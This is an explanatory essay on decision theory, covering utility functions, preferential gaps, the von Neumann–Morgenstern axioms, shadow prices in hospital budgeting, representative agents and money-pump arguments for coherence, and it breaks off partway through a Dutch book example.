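# Whether bounded or incoherent agents have a single utility function and consistent exchange rates

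## What does it mean for an agent to have a utility function?

An agent has a utility function if numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always picks the option with the highest number, or the highest expected number when chance is involved. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a committee or a computer program. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers, investors and firms. Philosophers use them to describe what rational choice would look like, and some AI safety researchers use them to predict how capable AI systems would behave.

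A well-known argument holds that an agent that wastes nothing must act as if it had a single utility function, and must trade every good against every other at consistent rates. Real agents have limited time and memory, and many have inconsistent preferences. How far the argument applies to them depends on what it means to have a utility function, which decision theorists define using the simpler notion of preferences.

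### Preferences, indifference and gaps

An agent's preference relation specifies, for any two options A and B, whether the agent ranks A at least as high as B, written A ≽ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines strict preference and indifference in terms of this relation. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. It is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, if A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

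That leaves a case in which neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A. Suppose Maria has two job offers, one at a school in her home town and one on a research ship. She has thought about them for weeks and prefers neither. Now the school adds £50 a year to its offer. If Maria was indifferent, this settles the matter: the jobs were exactly level and one of them has just become better. If she still has no preference, she was never indifferent. She has a preferential gap, meaning that she prefers neither option and still prefers neither after one of them improves slightly. (A rise of £20,000 might well decide it. Gaps have a width.)

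Maria will take one of the jobs whichever attitude she has, so a single choice won't reveal it. Some economists define preference as whatever the agent chooses, which rules out gaps because the agent always chooses something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preference as a judgement that explains the choice. But even someone who looks only at behaviour could find the gap by repeating the offers many times. Maria would sometimes pick the school over the ship and sometimes the reverse, which suggests that the two have equal utility. But she would also sometimes pick the ship over the school plus £50, even though she would always pick the school plus £50 over the school alone, and no assignment of utilities fits all of these choices.

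### The four axioms and the theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed exactly which preferences fit a utility function when outcomes are uncertain. Their options are lotteries, in the technical sense of any option that yields known outcomes with known probabilities. Write pA + (1−p)B for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B can themselves be lotteries. The axioms are:

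- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent has no preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some probability p for which pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any probability p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing both options with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

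Now take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. A preference relation on those lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU(A) = Σ p(o)·u(o).

Here EU is expected utility, p(o) is the probability that lottery A gives to outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Mathematicians call a result of this kind a representation theorem.

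An agent that satisfies all four axioms has such a function, and an agent that breaks even one of them does not. Textbooks also tend to leave implicit the assumption that only the final probabilities count, which Stefánsson lists as a fifth axiom in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Under this assumption, a prize that depends on three heads in a row is worth as much as the same prize when it depends on drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight.

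People often object to the continuity axiom by asking who would accept any risk of death for £10. Stefánsson replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, which also means risking death for £10. The completeness axiom is harder to defend. Stefánsson quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it perhaps the most questionable axiom, since it requires a definite ranking even of far-fetched options that the agent will never face. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences. Someone who knows which of five dishes she likes best can order dinner without ranking the other four.

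### Reading off a number

The theorem also provides a way to measure utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with holidays. A traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If we set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. To find u(Bangkok), we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0, so by continuity she is indifferent at some p in between. If that p is 3/4, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

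That number affects choices she has not made yet. Suppose she can have either a 50% chance of Bangkok or a 40% chance of Cardiff, and gets Amsterdam otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.375 and 0.4, so she should choose the Cardiff lottery. If she strictly prefers the Bangkok lottery, she has violated one of the axioms.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, the same answers would put Bangkok at 4, three quarters of the way between them. The new function is 4u + 1, and any function au + b with a positive describes the same preferences as u. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, with different zeros and degrees of different sizes. Changing the scale preserves the relative sizes of differences in utility, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either scale. It doesn't preserve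 ratios of the utilities themselves, so the function can't show that one city is twice as good as another. Nor can it be used to compare people, since two travellers could give identical answers even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the other two cities.

Utility measured in this way is cardinal, which means that the differences between the numbers are meaningful, as well as their order. An ordinal utility function represents only the order, and it requires weaker assumptions. Over a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee one. But averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. Suppose one 50-50 gamble has prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another has prizes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers show only order, the top prize could just as well be numbered 10, which leaves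 the ranking of the prizes unchanged but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

### Exchange rates

Suppose an agent's utility u depends on how much it has of two goods, x of the first and y of the second. The marginal utility of a good is the extra utility per unit from having slightly more of it, written ∂u/∂x for the first good and ∂u/∂y for the second. The agent's exchange rate between the goods is the ratio of their marginal utilities, (∂u/∂x) / (∂u/∂y). For small trades, this is how much of the second good the agent would give up per unit of the first.

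Suppose a household with x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans has the utility function u = √x + √y. The marginal utilities are 1/(2√x) and 1/(2√y), so the exchange rate is √(y/x) grams of beans per gram of rice. With this same utility function, the household will give up about 3 grams of beans for a gram of rice when it has 4 kilos of rice and 36 of beans, 1 gram when it has 25 kilos of each, and a third of a gram when it has 36 kilos of rice and 4 of beans.

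This is ordinary diminishing marginal utility. Stefánsson describes the same thing for money, where a pound is worth less to a person the more pounds she already has. Exchange rates can therefore be consistent without being constant. A household that gives up 3 grams in January and 1 gram in March may have changed its rate only because it has eaten its beans. To show that the household had contradicted itself, an observer would have to find two different rates at the same holdings. A constant rate is a special case, which arises with a function like u = 3x + y.

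The ratio does not depend on the scale of u either. If u is replaced with au + b, the b drops out on differentiating and the a cancels. The same cancellation occurs for any smooth relabelling of the numbers whose slope is always positive, which keeps their order. Exchange rates between goods in hand therefore need only ordinal utility, although lotteries require cardinal utility.

### Describing, computing, and being obliged

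"This agent has a utility function" can mean that a utility function describes its choices, that the agent computes one, or that it ought to choose as if it had one. People easily confuse these three claims, and each requires different evidence.

The theorem supports only the descriptive claim, and only for agents that satisfy the axioms. Stefánsson writes that such an agent "can be represented as" maximising expected utility, because the numbers describe the agent's preferences and need not match anything the agent recognises in itself. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* describes expected utility as a standard for assessing decisions, which leaves open how anyone should reach them.

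Whether an agent computes expected utilities is a question about its insides. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it a serious drawback of the classical picture that it assumes unlimited computing power, since the agent would have to update its beliefs exactly and then search an exponentially large space of possible futures. Economists have traditionally answered that they only want to represent and predict choices, and that it doesn't matter what goes on in anyone's head. Philosophers of economics complain that this gives up too much, and I think they have a point — 

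if utility is only a summary of choices, then "she chose it because it had the highest expected utility" explains nothing. Advice runs into the same trouble, because an adviser who recommends the option with the highest utility needs the utilities to exist before the choice.

The best-known test case for what agents ought to do comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the first of two choices, a person chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she chooses between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse inequality. No utility function over these sums of money fits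 both preferences, because together they violate independence.

So the descriptive claim is false of these people, at least for these options. People disagree about whether their choices are a mistake. Leonard Savage, who proved a similar theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, made Allais's choices himself, then decided he had made an error and changed his mind. Others keep the preferences after reflection, and some philosophers, including Stefánsson, have defended them as rational. The mathematics can't settle this, since it shows only what follows from the axioms. The normative claim needs a separate argument for the axioms, such as a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that leaves the agent with less than it started with. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, go further and argue that representation theorems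 can neither tell us what an agent's utilities are nor justify the rule that it should maximise them.

### Bounded agents and incoherent agents

An agent is bounded if it has limited time, memory, attention or computing power. It is incoherent if no single utility function fits its choices over a stated set of options. The set must be stated because an observer who can redescribe the options freely can make almost any behaviour fit. Calling an agent incoherent is not a criticism. If Maria's choices show her preferential gap, she is incoherent by this definition, but it remains an open question whether that makes her worse off.

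A bounded agent can be perfectly coherent. A program that always buys the cheapest ticket needs almost no computing power, and the function u = −price describes everything it does. Shoppers' limited computing power also need not show up in their purchase data, even though finding the best basket of goods within a budget is computationally hard in the worst case. *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2010) proves that if a set of purchase data fits any utility maximiser, it also fits one whose utility function is easy to maximise, in the sense that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The result covers only consumer theory, and it doesn't show that hurried shoppers are consistent.

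An agent can also be incoherent without being short of computing power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares cars by whichever feature stands out in each pairing. Speed stands out between A and B, and B is at least as fast. Safety stands out between B and C, and C is at least as safe. Beauty stands out between A and C. If A is more beautiful, the buyer ranks B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and A strictly above C, which violates transitivity. A computer with unlimited power could follow this rule without error and would produce the same cycle. The philosopher John Broome would reply that if the comparison really changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of the option should include that change, which removes the cycle.

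In practice the two conditions may still occur together. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the four axioms and found that models which generate reasoning before they answer complied more often. Extra thinking can remove contradictions that come from haste, but it would not help the car buyer, whose rule produces circular preferences however carefully he applies it.

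## Why should an agent that wastes nothing trade at one set of prices?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with axioms about preferences. A different argument begins with an idea that is easier to accept, which is that an agent should not throw away things it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives a well-known version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His main example is a hospital administrator called Robert, whom he borrows from a psychology experiment on taboo trade-offs. Robert has $100 million to spend, and his options include these:

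| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| A liver transplant for one child | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |

Assume that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally and doesn't care about money. Suppose he pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines that would cost the same in total. If he cancelled the transplant and bought the machines, he would save 30 lives instead of 1. So if Robert is saving as many lives as he can, he never pays a high price to save one life while refusing to save another at a lower price. There must be some cut-off, say $500,000, such that he funds the options that save a life for less and rejects the ones that cost more.

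Robert therefore acts as if a life had a price in dollars, even though he values dollars only for what else they could buy. Economists use the term shadow price for what one more unit of a limited resource would add to the goal. If Robert's cut-off is $500,000 per life, the shadow price of a dollar is 1/500,000 of a life.

Like a utility function, this price only describes Robert's choices, and more than one price may fit them. Yudkowsky imagines that Robert funds every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with no options in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then describe his choices equally well.

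### Equal marginal returns

Most programmes don't save lives at a fixed price. The first million dollars spent on ambulances probably saves more people than the tenth. To allow for this, let x_i be the amount that Robert spends on use i, and let f_i(x_i) be the number of lives it saves. With a budget of B, his problem is to

maximise Σ f_i(x_i), subject to Σ x_i = B and every x_i ≥ 0.

Write f_i′ for the marginal return on use i, meaning the extra lives saved per extra dollar. If Robert moves a small amount ε from use i to use j, the number of lives saved changes by about

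ε · (f_j′(x_j) − f_i′(x_i)).

If use j has the higher marginal return, this is positive and the move saves lives, so the original plan wasn't the best. In the best plan, every use that receives money must have the same marginal return, usually written λ and called the shadow price of the budget. A use that receives nothing must have a marginal return of λ or less at its first dollar.

For example, suppose there are only two programmes, and x million dollars saves 80√x lives if spent on ambulances and 60√x if spent on vaccines. The marginal returns, 40/√x and 30/√x, are equal when Robert spends $64 million on ambulances and $36 million on vaccines. Each programme then saves 5 more lives per extra million, so λ = 5. This plan saves 640 + 360 = 1,000 people, compared with about 990 if he splits the money evenly. If his budget rises to $101 million, the best plan saves about 1,005.

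Under this plan, saving one more life costs $200,000 in either programme, although the average cost per life saved is only $100,000. An auditor judging whether Robert should accept a new programme at $150,000 per life would need the marginal figure. Robert should move money into the new programme because it saves a life for less than $200,000, even though it looks too expensive when compared with the average.

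Health economists use a simple version of this rule, in which a health system funds the treatments whose cost per unit of health is below some critical ratio. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, showed that choosing public projects is equivalent to dividing goods efficiently among people who value them. The simple rule assumes that each treatment's ratio stays the same as the treatment expands. Elbasha and Messonnier, in *Cost-effectiveness analysis and health care resource allocation*, argue that real health programmes often violate this assumption, and show that the usual ratio tests are then no longer optimal.

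### Alice's fruit

Robert had a single total to maximise. Suppose instead that he thinks a ten-year-old's life is worth five times a 70-year-old's. He will sometimes save two children rather than eight old people, so he no longer maximises the number of lives saved. Yudkowsky argues that his choices must still fit a consistent exchange rate between the two groups, and explains why with an example about fruit.

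Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She makes three trades:

| | Apples | Oranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| After giving 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After giving 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| After giving 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

She ends up with 3 fewer apples and the same number of oranges, so her strategy is dominated by not trading.

No constant exchange rate explains these trades. If an orange is worth r apples to Alice, the first trade is an improvement only if r is more than 4, and the second only if r is less than 2. A rate that varies with what she holds, like the household's rate for rice and beans, doesn't explain the trades either. If every trade is an improvement, 5 apples and 1 orange must have higher utility than 8 apples and 1 orange, which is impossible for any utility function that increases with apples.

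Yudkowsky makes the same claim for any number of goods. He says that if no set of relative values fits an agent's trades, the agent could have rearranged those trades to end up with more. He adds in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. For choices under uncertainty, he refers the reader to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

Even in the fruit example, the conclusion depends on what Alice wants. A commenter on the post pointed out that she might dislike fruit. Suppose each apple is worth −2 to her and each orange −7, perhaps because the fruit is rotting. Her initial holdings are worth 8 × (−2) + 1 × (−7) = −23. After the three trades they are worth −21, −18 and −17, so she gains every time. Yudkowsky does require apples to have some positive value to her, but readers can easily miss this condition because nearly everyone likes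 apples.

Even if Alice dislikes fruit, she may still have wasted something. If she could have thrown it all away for free, she would have ended up with a value of 0, which is better than −17. An observer can't tell from the record of her trades whether she wasted anything, because it doesn't include what she wants or what else she could have done.

### Lumpy programmes and separate budgets

Robert's case relies on several more assumptions, including that he can move money in small amounts. Yudkowsky notes that Robert has only $100 million, so he can't buy a $200 million programme that saves 100,000 people, even though it costs only $2,000 per life. Similarly, if he has $4 million left, he might have to spend it on saving 8 people because he can't afford to save 15 for $5 million.

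Lumpiness can also make him turn down a cheap option that he can afford. Suppose he has $10 million and three options. One costs $6 million and saves 12 people, which is $500,000 per life. The other two cost $5 million each and save 9 people each, or about $556,000 per life. Funding the first would leave him with $4 million, too little for either of the others, so his best plan is to fund the other two and save 18 people. He has wasted nothing, but no single price per life fits his choices, because he rejected the programme with the lowest cost per life and funded two with a higher one.

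The physicist Hugh Everett analysed problems like this in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. The method is to pick a cut-off and see which plan results. Everett found that, for any set of options, a plan found this way is always the best available for the amount it costs. But there may be no cut-off that gives the right total. Robert would fund only the $6 million programme with a cut-off of $525,000 per life, and all three programmes, for $16 million, with a cut-off of $600,000. At the exact cut-off where the $5 million programmes become worth funding, he can add one of them and spend $11 million, but there is no cut-off at which he would spend $10 million.

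The problem becomes minor when each option is small compared with the budget. If Robert funds programmes in order of cost per life, starting with the lowest, until he reaches one he can't afford, he falls short of the best plan by fewer lives than that programme would have saved. A hospital with thousands of small purchases can therefore come very close to its best plan by using a single price.

Another assumption is that Robert can spend any dollar on anything. Suppose a donor gives him $20 million that he may use only for transplants. He might then pay $1 million per life from the gift while refusing to pay $600,000 per life from his main budget. These choices are consistent because he can't move money between the two pots, so each has its own shadow price. Two hospitals with separate budgets can likewise both be efficient while paying different prices per life. Neither administrator can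 move money to the other hospital, but a government that could would save more people by doing so.

Other resources may be scarce besides money. Suppose the hospital is also short of operating theatre time, and each extra hour would save one hundredth of a life, while a dollar still saves one 500,000th. An operation that costs $200,000 and takes 80 hours uses resources that would otherwise save 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 lives, so Robert should refuse it if it saves only one person. He should accept a drug that saves one person for $400,000 and needs no theatre time, because the money would otherwise save only 0.8 lives. An observer who looked only at his spending would think he had refused to save one life for $200,000 but paid $400,000 to save another.

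Robert also has to know what each option will achieve. If he believes that a scanner saves 10 people when it saves 2, he will fund it at a price that looks absurd to anyone who knows the true number. His choices may be consistent given his own estimates, so an observer would need those estimates to find his price.

The same problem arises when an agent doesn't know what it will be offered later. Suppose Alice likes fruit after all and wants exactly one orange. On Monday she buys one for 4 apples. On Tuesday someone offers her another for 3 apples, and she refuses because she no longer needs it. Waiting would have saved her an apple, but buying on Monday was sensible if she had no reason to expect Tuesday's offer. To do better, she would have had to guess about the future.

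### A plan that no weights select

The equal-return condition can be misleading when returns increase with scale. Suppose Robert has $10 million for two programmes, and each saves x² people if it receives x million dollars. An even split satisfies the condition because both programmes have the same marginal return, but it saves 25 + 25 = 50 people, the fewest of any way to spend the full $10 million. Giving all the money to one programme saves 100.

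Increasing returns cause a deeper problem when there is more than one goal. Imagine a hospital with enough money for one good specialist unit or two poor ones. A children's unit would save 10 children and no adults, or (10, 0). An adults' unit would save 10 adults and no children, or (0, 10). Splitting the money would save 4 of each, or (4, 4). None of these plans dominates another. For example, the split saves fewer children than the children's unit but more adults.

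Suppose the hospital gives weight w₁ to each child and w₂ to each adult, and chooses the plan with the highest weighted total. The three plans score 10w₁, 10w₂ and 4w₁ + 4w₂. The larger weight is at least the average of the two, so the better specialist plan scores at least 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is more than the split scores unless both weights are zero. So a hospital that chooses the split has wasted nothing, but no constant exchange rate between children and adults explains its choice.

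We can plot each plan on a graph, with children saved on one axis and adults saved on the other. A pair of weights gives a family of parallel lines sloping downwards, each joining points with the same weighted total. To find the plan with the highest total, we move the line outwards until it reaches the last plan, where it is called a supporting line. The point (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5). So whatever the slope of the supporting line, it touches one of the specialist plans and not (4, 4).

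Researchers who study optimisation with several goals call a plan supported if it has the highest weighted total under some set of weights. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that every undominated plan is supported if the possible outcomes, together with every outcome worse than one of them, form a convex set. The converse doesn't need convexity, since a plan that maximises a weighted total with positive weights is never dominated. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) proves that no set of weights selects undominated plans like (4, 4), which an average of other plans would beat.

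Such cases are common when options come in whole units. *ParetoChat* (2026) warns that the weighted-sum method can miss them when the options are discrete. According to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019), most undominated solutions in such problems may be unsupported.

One response is to let the hospital toss a coin. If it builds the children's unit on heads and the adults' unit on tails, it saves 5 children and 5 adults on average. If we count this as the outcome (5, 5), it dominates the split, (4, 4). Allowing coins with any bias adds every point on the line between the two specialist plans. This makes the set convex, so every undominated plan now has weights that select it. The claim about prices then holds, but only because the split, which still has no weights that select it, now counts as a mistake.

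The hospital might reasonably object that the coin toss never produces the average outcome. It saves either 10 children and no adults, or 10 adults and no children. A hospital that thinks it especially bad to abandon a whole group may prefer saving 4 of each for certain to either result, and so to the coin toss. Calling this preference wasteful assumes that only the expected number of lives saved in each group matters. That assumption is about attitudes to risk, and it doesn't follow from wanting to save more lives.

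The hospital can still be coherent. If it maximises √x + √y, where x and y are the numbers of children and adults saved, the split scores 2 + 2 = 4, while each specialist plan, or any lottery between them, scores about 3.16. So a utility function explains the choice, although constant weights don't. Square roots reduce the advantage of the extreme plans. *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) studies when changing the scale of each goal makes an unsupported plan optimal for some weights.

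The example also shows that an exchange rate may be a poor guide to large trades. At (4, 4), the function √x + √y gives an exchange rate of one child for one adult. Yet the hospital refuses to give up 4 adults to save 6 more children. The rate applies only to small changes, and the hospital can't make any here.

### Traders with one set of prices

The argument about moving money also works when the resources belong to different people. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, gives an example with two farmers in *What's A "Market"?*. One can use her land to grow 5 tons of apples, 1 ton of bananas, or a proportional mixture. Her neighbour can grow 5 tons of apples, 20 tons of bananas, or a proportional mixture. If both are growing some of each, she can grow one more ton of apples by giving up 0.2 tons of bananas, while he grows one ton less of apples and 4 more tons of bananas.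 Together they then have the same amount of apples and 3.8 more tons of bananas. They can keep gaining this way until their trade-off rates are equal or one of them grows only one crop.

Stock traders reach a common exchange rate by swapping shares. Suppose one trader would give up two shares of Google for one of Tesla, while another would give up a share of Tesla for one of Google. Both gain if they trade at a rate in between. If trading is free and every trader owns some of both stocks, the swaps stop only when everyone has the same exchange rate. Wentworth supposes that a Google share costs $150 and a Tesla share $225. At the margin, each trader is then willing to swap three Google shares for two Tesla shares. The dollar price of each stock is enough to set the exchange rate between any two.

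The traders still want different things. One may be saving for retirement and another gambling, and they may hold quite different portfolios. Their rates agree because anyone whose rate differed would have had a profitable trade to make. Wentworth extends the idea to physical objects. Two objects that exchange heat end up at the same temperature, which he describes as a shared trade-off rate between energy and entropy, but this doesn't imply that they have a common goal.

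Common rates also require low trading costs. If buying and selling costs something, each trader has a range of rates at which she won't trade in either direction, and traders' rates can differ without waste as long as these ranges overlap. Some goods, such as health, can't be traded between people at all. One patient might give up a year's income for better health while another would rather have the money, but the second can't sell health to the first. Garber and Phelps (1997) derived a cost-effectiveness criterion from individual utilities and found that it varies with age, gender, income and attitude to risk. They concluded that a single criterion for a varied population is unlikely to be Pareto-optimal, which would mean that nobody could gain without someone else losing. A uniform price for health would therefore probably be wasteful.

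A central planner could reach the same allocation as a market, but Wentworth argues in reply to a comment that a planner who achieves a Pareto-optimal allocation must have implicit prices. He says that roughly this observation made shadow prices politically explosive in the Soviet Union. The commenter replied that most real markets don't achieve Pareto-optimal allocations in practice. Actual market prices are therefore consistent only to the extent that traders have made the mutually beneficial trades available to them.

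### When a group can count as one agent

An efficient market need not behave like one large agent with its own utility function, even though everyone in it faces the same prices. Suppose Asha and Ben each have a utility function. Asha always spends three quarters of her income on rice and the rest on beans, while Ben always spends a quarter of his on rice and the rest on beans.

Suppose Asha has £100 and Ben has £20, and that rice costs £1.25 a kilo and beans cost £1. Together they buy 64 kilos of rice and 40 kilos of beans. Now suppose Ben has the £100 and Asha has the £20, and that rice costs £1 a kilo and beans cost £1.25. Together they buy 40 kilos of rice and 64 kilos of beans.

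| | Asha's income | Ben's income | Price of rice | Price of beans | They buy | Cost of the other basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 | £100 | £20 | £1.25 | £1 | 64 kg rice, 40 kg beans | £114 |
| Case 2 | £20 | £100 | £1 | £1.25 | 40 kg rice, 64 kg beans | £114 |

In each case the pair spend £120, and could have bought the other case's basket for £114. If a single shopper made both choices, case 1 would show that she preferred the first basket to the second plus £6 of extra food, and case 2 would show the opposite. No utility function that increases with rice and beans fits both choices. Yet Asha and Ben have the same exchange rate as each other in each case. In case 1, both would give up 1.25 kilos of beans for a kilo of rice at the margin, so no swap between them would help both.

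The pair's purchases change because money moves to someone with different tastes. In 1953 the economist Terence Gorman worked out when this doesn't matter. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, state the condition he studied as

D(p, Σ y_i) = Σ D_i(p, y_i) for every distribution of incomes.

Here p is the list of prices, y_i is person i's income and D_i(p, y_i) is what that person buys. The condition requires the group's total purchases D to depend only on prices and total income.

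If £1 moves from Asha to Ben, their total purchases stay the same only if Ben spends it on exactly what Asha would have bought. Since this must be true whatever their incomes, rich and poor people must all divide an extra pound between goods in the same way. An Engel curve shows how much of a good a person buys at each level of income. Gorman's condition is that, for each good, everyone's Engel curves are straight and parallel.

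A group passes this test if, for example, everyone has the same tastes and spends the same share of income on each good however rich they are. It also passes if everyone spends each extra pound on the same single good, having already bought what they want of everything else. Asha and Ben fail because she would spend 75p of her next pound on rice and he would spend only 25p. Real households fail too, since a family that can barely afford food spends an extra pound on different things from a millionaire.

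Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, writes that few economists would find such assumptions plausible. He mentions an alternative in which people have different tastes, but each divides spending among goods in fixed proportions at every income, and each person's share of total income never changes. This would assume away the two cases above. Muellbauer (1976), in *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer*, found weaker conditions that allow curved Engel curves and some differences in taste. Under these conditions, the group behaves like a consumer whose income depends on how income is distributed, so the group's total income is no longer enough to predict its purchases.

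Jackson and Yariv studied a related question about utility instead of purchases. They asked when a group's average utility equals the utility that one representative person would get from the average allocation. They required the representative's utility function to belong to the same family as the members' functions, and proved that for private goods this is possible only if everyone's utility is linear in the goods, with the same constant exchange rates. If two people instead each get utility √x from x pounds, giving them 8 pounds each produces an average utility of about 2.83, while giving one 16 pounds and the other nothing produces 2. The average allocation is 8 pounds in both cases, so no function of it can match both averages.

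A defender of group agency could reply that the group cares about who gets what, as well as about the totals. The reply has some merit, because Jackson and Yariv note that if everyone's utility function is concave (has no increasing returns), every Pareto-optimal allocation maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. This is the supporting line again, with people's utilities in place of children and adults. But the weights can differ from one allocation to another. If we write Asha's and Ben's utilities as logarithms of what they consume, the weights that fit their purchases are proportional to their incomes, so Asha counts five times as much as Ben in case 1 and a fifth as much in case 2. The pair would have a single utility function only if something kept those weights fixed.

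Even when a group's purchases match those of a single consumer, that consumer's preferences may not be the group's. Kirman describes a numerical example by the economist Michael Jerison in which two people each receive a fixed share of total income. Their combined purchases are exactly those of one utility maximiser who prefers situation A to B, even though both people prefer B.

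## Do the theorems show that avoiding waste requires expected utility?

Robert's hospital and Alice's fruit are only examples, and it would take a theorem to show that every agent that wastes nothing has a utility function. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, describes the result that people hoped for, which is that an agent must be following a dominated strategy if no consistent ordering of preferences fits its behaviour. AI safety researchers call a result like this a coherence theorem. People usually argue for one by taking the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in turn and showing how an agent that violates them would lose money.

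### Circular preferences

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose she has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. She then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. She now has the slice she started with and is a penny poorer. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the same point about someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. That person will spend a lot of money on taxis.

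Nadia could protect herself from this particular pump by looking ahead. If she knows that all three offers are coming, she can refuse the first. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that foresight doesn't save agents with circular preferences in general. Here is a pump of the kind they have in mind. Nadia has an onion slice, and she knows in advance that she will face up to three choices:

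1. She can pay a penny to keep the onion slice and leave, or stay.
2. If she stayed, she can take a pineapple slice and leave, or stay again.
3. If she stayed again, she can have either onion or mushroom for free.

Nadia reasons backwards. At the last choice she would take mushroom, because she prefers it to onion. So the middle choice is really between pineapple and mushroom, and she would take pineapple. The first choice is then between pineapple and onion minus a penny, so she pays the penny. She could have had the onion slice for nothing by staying twice.

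This is a good argument against preferences that go in a circle. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires transitivity, which is a stronger condition than having no circles. Suppose Nadia prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but has no preference between onion and mushroom. Her preferences aren't transitive, but they don't form a circle. She will pay to swap mushroom for pineapple and then pineapple for onion, but she has no reason to pay to go back to mushroom.

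Whether she can be pumped depends on what "no preference" means. If she is indifferent between mushroom and onion, she prefers mushroom plus a penny to onion. As long as she still prefers pineapple to mushroom plus a penny, her preferences are circular and the pump works. If she instead has a preferential gap, adding the penny doesn't create a preference, so her preferences aren't circular. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose 2023 essay on coherence theorems started much of the recent debate, made this point against a critic who thought the pizza pump established transitivity.

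Another critic tried to money-pump the agent with the gap by first offering her a free choice between onion and mushroom. She might pick mushroom, then pay a penny to upgrade to pineapple and another to upgrade to onion, which she could have had at the start. Thornley replied that an agent who knows about the upgrades will see that if she picks mushroom, she will end up with onion but two pennies poorer, so she will pick onion at the start.

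### Beliefs that lose money

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a gambler's credence (degree of belief) is 60% that a coin will land heads and 70% that it will land tails. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Exactly one ticket will win, so he spends $1.30 to get $1 and loses 30 cents however the coin lands. If his credences added up to less than 100%, a bookmaker could make a certain profit by buying the tickets from him instead of selling them to him.

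There is a similar argument about how beliefs should change. Suppose the gambler thinks there is a 50% chance that the barometer will fall, and a 60% chance of rain if it does. But if he actually saw it fall, his credence in rain would be only 50%. A bookmaker can then do the following:

- Sell him a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains, with a refund if the barometer doesn't fall.
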